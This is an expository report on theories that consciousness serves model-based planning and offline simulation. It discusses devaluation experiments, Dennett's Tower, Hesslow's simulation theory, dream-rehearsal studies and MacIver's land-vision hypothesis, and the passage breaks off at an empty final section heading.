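# Offline Simulation, Planning and Imagination as Functions of Conscious Experience

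## What is claimed when consciousness is said to serve planning

Consciousness is the capacity to have experiences, and biologists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about what, if anything, it is for. One family of proposals holds that consciousness evolved, or is useful now, because it lets an animal plan by trying out actions internally before performing them. In *The Evolutionary Functions of Consciousness*, the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025) complain that the science of consciousness has largely avoided the question of what consciousness is for.

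Suppose a rat comes to a fork in a path. The left branch is short but crosses open ground where an owl hunts, and the right branch is longer but runs under a hedge. The rat pauses, then goes right. It may have repeated the turn that was rewarded last time, or it may have worked out where each branch leads and compared the outcomes. Neither explanation refers to experience, and a navigation program also compares routes, though few people suppose that it feels anything. Anyone who claims that consciousness serves planning therefore needs to explain what would go differently, or worse, if the rat felt nothing during the pause.

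### The terms

A state is phenomenally conscious, or experienced, if there is something it is like for a creature to be in it, as with the painfulness of a pain or the look of red. A content is access conscious if it is available for reasoning, report and the control of action. A rat has access to the sight of an owl if that sight can steer whatever the rat does next, whether it runs, freezes or picks a path. Whether there is anything it is like for the rat to see the owl is a further question. Fitch and colleagues point out that the distinction is conceptual, and that the two may turn out to be aspects of a single biological phenomenon. The distinction matters here because experiments mostly measure access, while the boldest claims are about experience.

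A world model is an internal representation of how the environment changes, including how it responds to one's own actions. Planning, in the technical sense of model-based planning, means choosing an action by using a world model to compute what each option would lead to. Offline simulation means running through possible events internally, uncoupled from current sensory input and actual movement. It is one way to plan, though a very simple planner could use a stored fact instead ("left leads to the owl"). Imagination is the everyday word for offline simulation, but it usually implies that the simulation is experienced. Because that is in dispute, "offline simulation" is the safer term for what may be going on in a rat.

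"Function" is ambiguous too. A trait's function can be what it does now, its causal role in the living animal, or the effect for which natural selection favoured it in the animal's ancestors. Fitch and colleagues illustrate the difference with the ostrich, whose ancestors flew. Its wing feathers do nothing for flight but may now serve for display or for regulating temperature. Mikhalevich (2025) notes in *Consciousness at sea* that selection may first have favoured feathers for warmth and only later for flight, a change in function that biologists call exaptation.

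Experience could have a similar history. It might help people plan today even if selection first favoured it for another reason, or if it was never selected for and came along with some other trait. An experiment on living people can show what experience does now but cannot by itself show why it evolved. Mikhalevich adds that traits are usually suspected of being adaptations when they are complex and take substantial resources to maintain, and that nobody yet has independent evidence that consciousness meets either condition.

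### Habit and planning

Reinforcement learning, the computational theory of how agents learn to choose actions from reward, gives an exact form to the two things the rat may have done at the fork. Here is the planner's calculation:

Q(s,a) = Σ<sub>s′</sub> P(s′|s,a) [ r + γ max<sub>a′</sub> Q(s′,a′) ]

Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in the present situation s. The sum runs over every situation s′ that might follow, each weighted by its probability P. Inside the bracket, r is the reward on reaching s′, and the last term is the value of the best action a′ available there, multiplied by γ, a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Because Q appears on both sides of the equation, the planner must calculate later values the same way, following a branching tree of possibilities until the branches end. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition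 between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, call this tree search. Their version leaves out the discount and puts all reward at the end of a trial.

Habitual control, or model-free control, skips the tree. It keeps one stored number for each action in each situation and nudges that number after every attempt:

new Q = old Q + α [ r + γ max<sub>a′</sub> Q(s′,a′) − old Q ]

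The learning rate α sets how much a single attempt can change the stored value. Daw and colleagues call the method caching. Looking up a cached value is quick and takes almost no computation, but the value records only how good things have been, not what the reward was.

A rat lives in a box with a lever and a chain. The lever yields pellets worth 10 to the rat, and the chain yields sugar worth 6. Each trial ends with the food, so the γ term is zero, and each action always works, so P is 1. The planner computes 1 × (10 + 0) = 10 for the lever and 6 for the chain, and selects the lever. (If the lever worked only half the time, its value would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and the planner would select the chain.) After enough training, the habitual controller has stored the values 10 and 6 and also selects the lever, so an observer could not tell which controller the rat was using.

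The experimenter then removes the value of the pellets away from the lever, for instance by letting the rat eat them and then making it ill. The planner puts r = 0 for pellets into the same formula, gets 0 for the lever against 6 for the chain, and switches at the first opportunity. The habitual controller still stores 10 for the lever, because the rat has not pressed it since the illness, so the rat keeps pressing. With α at 0.1, each worthless press removes a tenth of the stored value, which falls to 9, 8.1, 7.3, 6.6 and then 5.9, so the sixth choice goes to the chain. The evidence for which controller the rat is using therefore comes from its first few choices, before new experience has lowered the stored value enough to change its behavior.

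Model-based planning is more flexible than looking up a stored value, but Kool and colleagues (2018) note that it inevitably takes more time and resources. This is one reason to expect an animal to have both methods.

### The devaluation test

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) applied this logic to real rats, with a lever and no chain. Hungry rats pressed the lever for one food and received a second food whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and the other an aversion to the free food. According to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, the earned food was sucrose pellets, and an injection of lithium chloride made the rats ill. When the rats were returned to the lever and no food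 was delivered, those averse to the earned food pressed less than the other group.

The second food rules out a general loss of appetite as the explanation for the difference, because both groups had acquired an aversion and a later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. Withholding food during the test, which psychologists call testing in extinction, rules out another explanation. If pressing the lever had still delivered the unpleasant pellets, even a purely habitual rat could have learned during the test to press less.

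As Balleine and colleagues describe them, Robert Rescorla's experiments of the early 1990s come closer to the worked example. His rats had a lever and a chain, one of which delivered pellets and the other a sucrose solution. After a single pairing of one food with illness, the rats performed the action that had produced that food less often.

In the studies that Daw and colleagues review, moderately trained rats respond to devaluation, but rats trained extensively on one lever for one food keep pressing after the food is devalued. Rats with lesions of the dorsolateral striatum, a region associated with habit, still respond to devaluation after extensive training, while rats with lesions of the prelimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, fail to respond even after moderate training.

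Sensitivity also survives long training when two actions earn two different foods, so the stubborn rat in the worked example is a little artificial. A real rat in that box would probably have switched. Daw and colleagues explain this by supposing that the brain runs both controllers and follows whichever is less uncertain. Having two actions spreads the same amount of experience more thinly, which hurts the cached values more because caching uses data less efficiently.

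A rat that passes shows at least that some representation of the outcome helps to control its action. Drummond and Niv (2024) connect this idea with the psychologist Edward Tolman, who held that animals learn what their actions lead to. The idea implies a second test, since such an animal should also stop when its action no longer produces the outcome. Passing does not show that the rat felt anything. Nor does it show that the rat ran through a sequence of events, because in a one-step problem, a single link from lever to pellet and a current value for pellets would be enough. A drop in responding does not always come from planning, either. Balleine and colleagues attribute the drop in actions performed just before the food arrives to a Pavlovian process, in which learned signals of food directly strengthen or weaken behaviour.

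### Four views of what experience contributes

The planner's formula is a convenient way to show where experience might play a role in planning. Most of the debate can be organised around four answers. The names used for them are this report's own, and their defenders may not use them.

On the rehearsal view, the process of simulating an action, from state s through action a to the resulting state s′, is itself conscious, and it works because it is conscious. A natural starting point for this view is Daniel Dennett's "Popperian creature", an animal that tests candidate actions internally before risking them. If the view is right, planning should suffer when the experience of simulating is absent. People who report no mental imagery should plan worse than others, unless they rehearse in some other conscious form, such as words. Simulations that run entirely outside awareness should not be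 able to support planning equally well.

The reality-monitoring view places experience at s, the situation from which planning starts. A planner needs a firm estimate of the current state of the world and must not confuse that estimate with its simulations. On this view, consciousness marks the percept that reflects the present world. The simulations can then be largely unconscious, which contradicts the rehearsal view. Without awareness, the flexible use of a stimulus should fail. A person who does not consciously see a warning sign might still react to it out of habit, but should not be able to use it in making a plan.

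On the felt-value view, experience supplies r. Choosing between pellets and sugar, or between food and safety, requires a common scale, which feeling provides. Fitch and colleagues report a similar proposal from Brown and Birch, in which valence, the goodness or badness of a state, acts as a common currency among drives competing in the moment. The felt-value view extends this role to imagined outcomes. It predicts that someone who could foresee outcomes accurately but felt nothing about them would choose badly, and that a change in an outcome's worth has to be felt before it can guide a plan. *The value of consciousness* (2025) defends a related thesis, that experience has intrinsic value for the organisms that have it. This thesis concerns why anything matters to an animal at all, and someone could accept it without thinking that feelings rank outcomes.

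Mikhalevich raises a problem for accounts that rest on valence. Selection may have favoured valence and produced experience only as a by-product. Experience counts as the adaptation only if it and valence are parts of one trait, and biologists have not agreed on how to tell where one mental trait ends and another begins.

On the by-product view, experience accompanies planning but contributes nothing to it. *The Mind-Evolution Problem* (Gutfreund, 2018) explains why this view is attractive. Selection acts on an animal's behavior, which neural circuits fully cause. An antelope fleeing a lion needs to run fast, and evolutionary theory does not explain why it also needs to feel terror. One reply is that the terror is the activity of certain circuits under another description, so selecting one selects the other. Gutfreund answers that feelings then have no place in the evolutionary explanation.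 That seems half right. If the terror is the neural activity, it does everything the activity does, but we still lack a reason why the activity is felt.

The strict by-product view predicts that removing experience while leaving all neural processing intact would change nothing else. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can test the weaker claim that each apparent benefit of experience comes from processing that also occurs without it. Mikhalevich warns against adopting the view by default, since it needs evidence of its own. Its defenders have to say which trait selection did favour and how development ties experience to that trait. She is discussing evolutionary by-products, and a trait that began as one could since have acquired a use.

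### From planning to consciousness

Claims about planning in crows, apes or rats often lead to a conclusion about their inner lives. Spelled out, the inference has several steps:

1. The creature adjusts its behaviour in ways that stored habits and inborn responses cannot explain.
2. The best explanation is that it plans, using a world model to compute what its options lead to.
3. It does so by offline simulation.
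4. In humans, planning of this kind depends on experience.
5. The same dependence holds in this creature.
6. Therefore the creature is conscious.

Behavioural experiments, of which the devaluation test is the simplest, provide evidence about steps 1 and 2. Brain recordings provide evidence about step 3 because they can detect neural activity that represents places or events not currently present. Evidence about step 4 comes from human experiments and clinical cases, where people can report what they did or did not experience.

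Animals' trained responses can partly substitute for speech. Fitch and colleagues describe monkeys that learned to hold down a button whenever they saw a face. When the monkeys were shown a face to one eye and a house to the other, they alternately held and released the button, much as people in the same situation report seeing the pictures alternate. The button presses are evidence of access, but treating them as a sign of experience already assumes something like step 5.

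Artificial systems that plan challenge step 5. If a machine can do the same computation without experience, planning as such does not require experience, and the step has to rest on something narrower, such as a brain mechanism that humans share with the animal. Whether the machine lacks experience is also open to argument. Evolutionary arguments and computer models of evolution are relevant too, because they indicate which animals faced conditions in which planning was advantageous. De Weerd and Dung (2025) give such considerations a foundational role in generating hypotheses about consciousness, which is a weaker role than confirming them.

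The main difficulty is the phrase "depends on" in step 4, because showing that planning and experience occur together in people would not establish dependence. Gutfreund objects to using correlations found in humans as criteria for other species, comparing this to concluding that every liquid is water because water is the liquid we meet most often. Even if dependence were demonstrated, *Pondering “consciousness”* (2025) raises a further objection to functional accounts in general, which is that they may explain what a creature can do with a content without explaining why any of it is felt.

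Even if experience is a by-product that contributes nothing to planning, planning would still be a good sign of experience if the two reliably occurred together. But the six steps cannot support inferring an absence of consciousness from an absence of planning, since a fish that acted only from habit might still feel pain.

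## Dennett's Tower and the view that conscious thought is rehearsal

The Popperian creature belongs to a larger scheme that the American philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the Tower of Generate-and-Test. Dennett introduced the scheme in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and revised it in *Kinds of Minds* (1996). On every floor, one process generates candidate solutions to a problem and another eliminates the bad ones. The floors differ in where the testing happens and in who suffers the consequences of mistakes.

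### One problem on four floors

Take a frozen pond with food on the far side. Some of the ice will hold an animal's weight and some will not.

Darwinian creatures have fixed behaviour, and only natural selection tests it. Animals that happen to inherit a reluctance to step onto dark ice drown less often and leave more offspring, so the reluctance becomes common over many generations without any individual learning anything.

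A Skinnerian creature, which Dennett names after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, varies its behaviour and keeps what works. If it steps onto thin ice and falls in, it is less likely to step there again. The habitual controller's update rule describes roughly this process. The method works only if the animal survives its first mistake and has inherited sensible rewards and punishments, since an animal that enjoyed falling in would learn to do it again.

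A Popperian creature tests the step internally before taking it. That morning it saw a branch break through the dark ice, so the trial ends in the water and it walks round. The test does not have to be very good to be useful. Suppose there are four ways across and one is fatal. An animal that chooses blindly has a 25% chance of dying. If it recognises the fatal route four times out of five and otherwise chooses blindly, its risk falls to 0.2 × 0.25, or 5%.

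Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, borrow tools for thinking from their culture, above all words. A person at the frozen pond may have a drill to measure the ice and know that four inches of clear ice will hold someone on foot, a rule based on the experience of people who fell in.

### Where the idea came from

Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist, described the Popperian idea in *The Nature of Explanation* in 1943. He suggested that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions. It could then try out alternatives, choose the best and react to situations before they arose. The Popperian floor of Dennett's tower takes its name from Karl Popper's remark that such a design "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2018)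 traces the phrase to a lecture Popper gave in Cambridge in November 1977.

Dennett had already set out the general principle in *Why the Law of Effect will not Go Away* (1974). His argument starts from the law of effect, the psychologist Edward Thorndike's claim that animals repeat successful actions and abandon unsuccessful ones. The paper opens with the poet Paul Valéry's remark that it takes two to invent anything, one to make up combinations and the other to choose among them. In Godfrey-Smith's summary, Dennett argues that all adaptive improvement must ultimately come from a generate-and-test process. The idea is appealing because a blind generator and a crude tester can together improve behaviour, so an explanation of intelligence does not have to assume any intelligence at the start.

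### How the filter works

Anything that sorts good options from bad in advance must contain information about the world. Dennett calls the place where this sorting happens an inner environment, and he warns against picturing it as a replica of the world. It need not contain a little hot stove that burns a little finger. He compares training pilots in a flight simulator with giving them a book that explains what may go wrong in the cockpit. Both methods are Popperian, because both let the pilot rule out bad moves without crashing. But only the simulator runs through events, so on Dennett's definition a Popperian creature might manage without offline simulation.

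One kind of filter uses the body's reactions. Dennett describes the animal as putting its options before a "bodily tribunal". If the thought of an action brings on nausea, vertigo or trembling, the action is probably a bad idea, and a strong enough reaction keeps it from winning the competition for execution. In one of his examples, a baby that has just learned to crawl hangs back from a sheet of glass over a drop. It has never fallen, but it has inherited the information behind its reaction from its ancestors. In another, a rat learns from its own experience to avoid a food after a drug has made it ill, like the rats in the devaluation experiments. Both reactions are mistaken in these cases, since the glass is solid and the food is harmless, but they err on the safe side.

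The neurologist Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis turns a similar idea into a testable claim about human decisions. In Dennett's version, a bodily reaction such as a surge of adrenaline could change the animal's choice whether or not the animal felt it.

### Whether a Popperian creature is conscious

Dennett does not treat Popperian testing as sufficient for consciousness. After describing Popperian creatures, he asks whether they have the ingredients for sentience yet, and he declines to say yes. His working hypothesis is that sentience is not an extra ingredient and that it comes in every grade, from the nearly robotic to the human. He adds that Popperian creatures behave *as if* they had asked themselves what to think about next, though they need not have done so.

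Dennett's requirements for being Popperian are also far weaker than his requirements for imagining. He places mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians, fish and even many invertebrates on the Tower's third floor, with the Popperian creatures, because they use general information to sort their options before acting. Yet later in the book he asks the reader to picture a man in a white lab coat climbing a rope with a red bucket in his teeth, and he doubts that a chimpanzee could picture this, even if it were familiar with all the parts.

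For Dennett, a content is conscious when it beats other contents in the competition to control behaviour and so has lasting effects. In people, language turns the brain into an echo chamber where thoughts linger long enough for us to review and rehearse them. He sees no clear threshold among minds until he reaches language users, so the consciousness he is readiest to talk about is on the Gregorian floor.

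This view is somewhat strained, because an option that survives a fish's inner trial has also won a competition to control behaviour and should therefore be slightly conscious by the first part of the criterion. Dennett could accept that, since he thinks consciousness comes in degrees. But a habit that wins control would then be slightly conscious too, and consciousness would no longer have a special connection to simulation.

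### Whether the floors come in order

Godfrey-Smith objects to the Tower's shape. He calls a series of capacities tower-like if each must evolve before the next, or at least always does, so that every animal with a later capacity also has the earlier ones. He then checks Dennett's floors against what biologists know about animal learning.

Godfrey-Smith finds a group missing between the Darwinian and Skinnerian floors. These creatures, which he calls Humean after David Hume, learn by classical conditioning that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food, but they do not learn by trial and error. Using a 2013 review of invertebrate learning by Perry, Barron and Cheng, he notes that classical conditioning appears almost everywhere, including in a worm with 302 neurons and a sea anemone. Learning from the consequences of one's own actions is less widespread.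 Bees, crabs and crickets do it, but nobody has reported it in spiders or wasps. Humean creatures therefore probably evolved before Skinnerian ones, so the first improvement on inherited behaviour was probably not a generate-and-test mechanism.

He thinks the order breaks down altogether above the Skinnerian floor. Bees trained to pick the larger of two objects can apply the rule to sizes they have never seen, and they seem to map their surroundings. Stingrays and tortoises can imitate. In a 2014 experiment, New Caledonian crows failed to use an action of their own to reproduce an effect they had observed, but two-year-old children succeeded. These abilities seem to follow separate paths that sometimes rejoin, and Popperian testing may draw on several of them. Learning from others, which the Tower places at the top, occurs in various animals that nobody considers planners.

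Some of this criticism does not apply to Dennett's view. He says that the floors almost certainly do not mark distinct historical periods and that different lineages took the steps in overlapping ways. His Gregorian creatures also do more than copy, since they think with tools that others designed, which an imitating tortoise does not do. Godfrey-Smith also admits that a review of what animals have learned cannot show what they are unable to learn. Still, Dennett describes Gregorian creatures as successors to Popperian ones, and his sequence does not include Humean creatures.

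Godfrey-Smith's other, stronger objection is that if using information to filter one's first moves is enough to be Popperian, then classical conditioning is enough. Dennett's own examples support him. The rat's aversion to a food is ordinary conditioning, and the baby's fear at the edge of the glass is inherited. An animal that fears dark ice because it once got soaked will stay off the pond, but it need not have worked out what would happen if it stepped on the ice. In the planner's formula, the situation or the action has acquired a bad value without the animal computing the next state, s′.

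Godfrey-Smith counts a creature as Popperian only if its internal test assesses consequences. By that standard people are Popperian creatures, and some mammals and birds may be. This is the right standard for judging whether planning shows consciousness, because an animal that meets only Dennett's standard has not been shown to simulate anything. *Some different ways to think* instead orders minds by how far their inner representations have become free of perception. That ordering may suit questions about imagination better than a ranking by type of trial and error.

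### Hesslow's simulation theory

Dennett leaves the machinery of the inner environment open. Germund Hesslow, in *Conscious thought as simulation of behaviour and perception* (2002), proposes a mechanism in which thinking is simulated interaction with the environment. It rests on three assumptions:

- **Covert action.** The brain's motor areas can prepare an action, much as they do for a real one, while the movement itself is held back.
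- **Covert perception.** The brain can activate its own sensory areas in the way that an outside stimulus would.
- **Anticipation.** Preparing an action can set off the sensory activity that normally follows the action, because the two have gone together in the past.

At the pond, the animal prepares to step onto the dark ice. This revives some of the sensory activity it had when ice cracked underfoot, which arouses fear, and the fear stops the step. If the simulated ice had held, the simulated view from it could have prompted the animal to prepare another step, and so on. Hesslow stresses that no inner agent has to run or judge the simulation, because learned emotional reactions evaluate it.

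Hesslow applies this to an experiment that Tolman and Gleitman published in 1949. Rats explored a T-shaped maze with food in both arms, one ending in a dark box and the other in a light one. The experimenters then gave the rats electric shocks in a separate dark chamber. Back in the maze, the rats went straight to the light box, although both turns had earned them the same food. On Hesslow's account, when a rat at the junction begins to turn towards the dark box, this calls up the sight of the box, which now frightens it. He explains the devaluation test in the same way.

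The evidence for the three assumptions is uneven. People who had walked blindfolded to familiar places took about as long to imagine the walk as to make it. Imagining a face activates a brain region that also responds to seen faces, and damage that includes this region impairs both recognising and imagining faces. Hesslow concedes that anticipation, which the rat example relies on most, has the least direct support. He still kept all three assumptions in *The current status of the simulation theory of cognition* (2011).

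If the mechanism works as described, Godfrey-Smith's stricter standard is easier to meet than he suggests. He suspects that a real internal test may need causal reasoning, though he allows that there may be other ways to do it. But Hesslow's rat assesses a consequence using only learned associations.

Hesslow argues that because simulation produces internal input that resembles perception, the experience of an inner world will inevitably accompany it. Since he thinks that all mammals share the basic mechanisms, rats and cows should have inner worlds too. But this follows only if any activity sufficiently like perceptual activity is experienced, and brains process a good deal of sensory input without awareness. Hesslow also accepts that unconscious components can add up to an inner conversation.

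Hesslow's theory also differs from the rehearsal view in the role it gives experience. It explains simulation through associations between actions and their results, which experience accompanies. Hesslow ties simulation closely to experience but doesn't assign experience a function, so he is closer to the by-product view than his title suggests.

### Simulation for social life

Baumeister and Masicampo (2010), in *Conscious thought is for facilitating social and cultural interactions*, argue that conscious thought does have a function, which is internal. In their view, it lets people build meaningful sequences, such as sentences, stories, chains of reasoning and simulations of absent events. They compare these sequences to short films that the brain makes for itself, through which its different parts can share information. They reject the assumption that conscious thought exists mainly to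 take in information from the natural environment or to control action directly.

People can use these simulations to explore the options in a complex decision, understand someone else's point of view, or imagine how a quarrel might have gone differently. Baumeister and Masicampo link the simulations closely to speech because they think the human mind evolved for communicating and sharing information once our species had come to rely on culture to survive. Their typical case would be someone preparing to ask for a raise rather than an animal deciding whether to cross a pond.

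Baumeister and Masicampo's account comes closer to the rehearsal view than anything in Dennett or Hesslow, but it applies to far fewer animals because it depends on putting sentences together, which a rat can't do. It is also harder to test, since they hold that conscious thought influences behaviour mostly indirectly. An experiment that finds people choosing well without conscious deliberation, in a task lasting a few seconds, would be only weak evidence against it. Sharing information among parts of the brain also explains access to that information but not experience.

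### Imagination as a later stage

Ginsburg and Jablonka hold in *How Did Consciousness Evolve?* that planning arrived too late to explain why consciousness evolved. They look for the simplest conscious animals using a marker they call unlimited associative learning. An animal with this ability can learn about new, complex patterns, build further learning on them, link events separated in time, and readily revise the value of what it has learned. They argue that an animal could not do all this without the capacities that most researchers associate with minimal consciousness, including selective attention, integration over time and a distinction between self and world.

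No part of Ginsburg and Jablonka's marker of consciousness requires an animal to imagine the future. They suggest that the first conscious animals lived in the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago, and explored the world guided by what they had learned. In their account, selection for better learning later produced animals in some lineages that could recall particular events and recombine the pieces into plans. They put these imaginative animals, which include elephants, dolphins and great apes, on the third floor of Dennett's tower. They put fish and mice on the second floor, which Dennett would not have done, though they accept that some fish have a limited imagination.

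Zacks, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2022), in *The Futures of the Past*, develop the account of the later stage. They looked for episodic-like memory, the animal counterpart of remembering particular events, across vertebrates. They then compared the behavioural evidence with the size and organisation of the hippocampus, a brain structure central to such memory. From limited data, they conclude that the ability evolved several times in parallel by enriching minimal consciousness. They regard the imagination that makes planning possible as a major transition in its own right.

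If this history is right, experience could not have first evolved for planning, because it existed before planning began, though planning might have made use of it later. But the argument assumes that unlimited associative learning is a reliable marker of experience. If such learning can occur without experience, imagination and consciousness could have appeared at the same time.

Identifying which animals imagine is also hard. In a 2026 paper on the neural basis of imagination (abstract in KLI's *New Publication*, 2026), Zacks and Jablonka say that behavioural data have not been enough to judge how much animals imagine. They turn to the default mode network, a set of brain regions central to human imagination, and trace its origin to changes in the neocortex and hippocampus at the base of the mammal lineage. They expect birds to have a network with similar functions.

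### Dreaming as a test

Dreams are simulations that people experience while the body mostly stays still. If conscious rehearsal is useful, dreaming is a natural place to look for the benefit.

The neuroscientist Antti Revonsuo proposed in *The reinterpretation of dreams* (2000) that dreaming evolved to simulate threats. Ancestors who practised spotting and escaping dangers in dreams would have coped better with real ones. The theory predicts that dreams contain many realistic threats, and that people who face real danger dream of more of them.

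In *The threat simulation theory of the evolutionary function of dreaming*, Valli, Revonsuo and colleagues (2005) reported support for the last prediction. Severely traumatised Kurdish children dreamed of more threatening events, and more severe ones, than Finnish children who had grown up in safety. In *Evolutionary function of dreams*, Zadra, Desjardins and Marcotte (2006) reported more mixed results from 212 recurrent dreams. Two-thirds contained a threat, and the dreamers usually responded sensibly. But fewer than 15% showed a realistic situation that mattered for survival or reproduction, and the dreamers rarely escaped the threat.

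Malcolm-Smith and colleagues (2008), in *Threat in dreams*, found the opposite of what the theory predicts. They compared 208 people in a high-crime area of South Africa with 116 in a low-crime area of Wales. The South Africans had more recent experience of life-threatening events but reported fewer threatening dreams. Across both groups, people escaped a threat in fewer than 2% of dreams, so the dreams gave them little practice at escaping. The Kurdish result could mean only that frightened children have frightening dreams. Counts of dream content cannot settle the matter, because they don't measure whether people do better afterwards.

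In *Dreaming of a Learning Task is Associated with Enhanced Sleep-Dependent Memory Consolidation*, Wamsley, Tucker and colleagues (2010) trained 99 people to find their way through a virtual maze and tested them again five hours later. In between, 50 of them took a nap and the rest stayed awake. According to *Impact of Pre-Sleep Visual Media Exposure on Dreams*, a 2024 review, 8% of participants, or four of the nappers, gave sleep reports that were unmistakably about the maze. Those four improved roughly ten times as much as the other nappers.

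Four people is a very small group, and they had done poorly in training, which left them more room to improve. Their dreams also didn't look much like rehearsal. One person reported only the music from the maze, and another drifted into a memory of visiting some bat caves, so neither was practising a route.

The people who stayed awake are more of a problem for the rehearsal view. Science News' *Dream a little dream of recall* reports that they got no such boost even if they thought about the maze. Thinking about a maze while awake is also conscious, so if conscious rehearsal were what helped, it should have helped them too.

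Robert Stickgold, the study's senior author, told Sleep Review that dreams are the brain's way of processing new information. But according to Science News, he emphasised that dreaming about a task does not cause the better memory. The two remarks are consistent if the sleeping brain strengthens the memory and the dream is a sign of this. *Autobiographical memory and hyperassociativity in the dreaming brain* similarly suggests that dreaming may reflect the reactivation of memories without being a necessary part of it.

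The association between dreaming about a task and remembering it better has held up fairly well. *The modulation of emotional memory consolidation by dream affect* notes that Wamsley and Stickgold found similar results after a full night's sleep. *Incorporation of fragmented visuo-olfactory episodic memory into dreams* calls the results from other tasks, from foreign languages to the computer game *Doom*, inconsistent, with five studies finding better memory in people who dreamed about what they had learned. Hudachek and Wamsley then pooled 16 studies in *A meta-analysis of the relation between dream content and memory consolidation* (2023) and found a memory advantage of about half a standard deviation.

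None of these studies separates the dream from the brain activity behind it. Researchers would have to compare sleepers whose brains reactivated the memory of the maze equally, but only some of whom dreamed about it. The comparison is difficult because a person who wakes and reports no dream may have had one and forgotten it.

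## Long-range vision, planning and telling the real from the imagined

In *Why Did Consciousness Evolve, and How Can We Modify It, Pt. III*, the neuroscientist MacIver bases an account of the origin of consciousness on the time that planning requires. He thinks planning is useful only if an animal has time between perceiving something and having to act on it. When it has very little, as when a predator is close behind, the only safe arrangement is a fast, direct link from the senses to the muscles. MacIver thinks vertebrates gained time to plan about 350 million years ago, when they moved from water onto land and began to see much farther.

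MacIver considers two other ways to open the gap, memory and communication. An animal that remembers where the berry bushes are can plan a route between them, starting with the farthest so that it ends up near home at dusk, even if it cannot sense anything beyond the next bush. A honeybee can learn from another bee's dance about flowers it has never visited. But both work best for things that stay where they are. They can bring a hunter to the hill where antelope graze, but the antelope keep moving, so the hunter has to see one from a distance to choose between ways of approaching it. MacIver therefore expects that the largest benefit came from long-range perception combined with a small working memory that could hold a few possible futures at once, which would mean that consciousness may arise only in a world where animals eat other animals.

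### How far animals can see

Water scatters and absorbs light. The share of a parallel beam that remains after a distance d is e<sup>−d/L</sup>, where L, the beam attenuation length, is the distance over which the beam loses 63% of its light. For bluish light, L is up to 24 metres in clear ocean water, 2 to 7 metres in coastal or fresh water, and more than 25,000 metres in air. Over 15 metres, a beam loses 95% of its light in water with an L of 5 metres, and less than 0.1% in air.

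How far an animal can see also depends on its eyes and on the size and contrast of what it looks at, so visual range grew by less than L did. MacIver and his colleagues estimate that the move to land increased visual range about a hundredfold. The volume in view grows with the cube of the range, so it became about a million times larger.

The extra range gives the animal more time. A fish in murky water may not notice a predator until it is one or two body lengths away. For a fish 25 centimetres long, that is half a metre at most, and a predator approaching at 2 metres per second covers it in a quarter of a second. If the fish could see a hundred times as far, it would have 25 seconds.

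### A chase on a grid

Mugan and MacIver (2020) used computer simulations of such encounters to find out when planning would help. A prey animal had to reach a safe square on a grid while a predator chased it, and obstacles on some squares could hide the two from each other. One kind of prey chose its moves by habit, and the other planned using a model of the grid and the predator. Mugan and MacIver generated many random layouts at each of several obstacle densities and counted how often each kind of prey survived.

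Planning did not help with the short visual range typical of water, because the prey had no time to plan. With long visual range, prey that planned could survive more often than prey that acted on habit, and their advantage was largest when the grid was moderately cluttered, like a savannah with patches of trees.

On an open plain, the predator can see the prey wherever it goes, so one route is about as good as another. In a dense thicket, neither animal can see far, and the prey has little information to plan with. Between these extremes, each move changes what the prey can see and what can see it. Going round the left side of a clump of trees might keep the predator in view, while the right side might lead straight into it. The prey needs to compare several moves before making the first one, and a stored value for "turn right" is not much use if the predator is in a different place each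 time.

These results support a claim about which habitats make planning useful for survival. The simulation doesn't represent experience, and an unconscious planner would have survived just as often. MacIver links planning to consciousness by treating them as more or less the same, which is close to the rehearsal view. Someone who accepts everything he says about vision on land could still ask why the planning has to be conscious.

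### Slow vision as a basis for planning

In an article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming and the philosopher Matthias Michel use the same ecology to defend a different view, which this report calls the reality-monitoring view. They are its main defenders, and they limit their argument to vision. The argument begins with how long people take to see something consciously.

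When a screen briefly shows a straight line with a gap in the middle and a rectangle fills the gap 200 milliseconds later, people report that the two pieces of the line were out of alignment, as they do when the rectangle is there from the start. Psychologists call this postdiction, because a later event changes how people perceive an earlier one. Fleming and Michel reason that if people had already consciously seen the line as straight, the rectangle would have come too late to change what they saw, so conscious perception of the line must have taken at least 200 milliseconds.

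Other experiments use longer intervals. A Vernier is a pair of short vertical bars, one slightly to the side of the other and above or below it. When a Vernier starts a moving stream of bars that have no offset, people see its offset carried along the stream, and they can tell whether it was to the left or to the right about 75% of the time. If a Vernier with the opposite offset appears in the stream up to 450 milliseconds after the start, the two offsets cancel out and people can only guess. This happens even when the experimenters explain the set-up and ask people to concentrate on the first Vernier. In other studies, people were more likely to report seeing a faint target if a cue drew their attention to its location, even when the cue came 400 milliseconds after the target had vanished.

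Fleming and Michel conclude that conscious vision generally takes at least 350 milliseconds, though they allow that this varies with the situation. A baseball thrown at 100 miles an hour reaches the batter in about 375 milliseconds, so by the time the batter consciously sees the ball leave the pitcher's hand, it has almost arrived. Fleming and Michel explain why batters don't notice any lag by distinguishing when an experience occurs from the time it represents. An experience that occurs after both the swing and the ball's arrival can still represent them as simultaneous.

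People can react to things much sooner than this. When shown two pictures, they can start moving their eyes towards the one containing an animal in less than 150 milliseconds. If conscious vision is slow, unconscious vision must be guiding such reactions, and conscious vision must serve a less urgent function. Fleming and Michel propose that this function is model-based planning. They also cite evidence that people respond inflexibly to stimuli they do not consciously see, including evidence from blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they deny seeing.

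Slowness might even be useful, because a planner needs a description that stays fixed long enough to plan with, even as the world changes. They propose that the brain collects evidence for a few hundred milliseconds, settles on an interpretation, plans from it, and then repeats the process. The animal therefore plans in what they call the "remembered present".

### Keeping simulations apart from percepts

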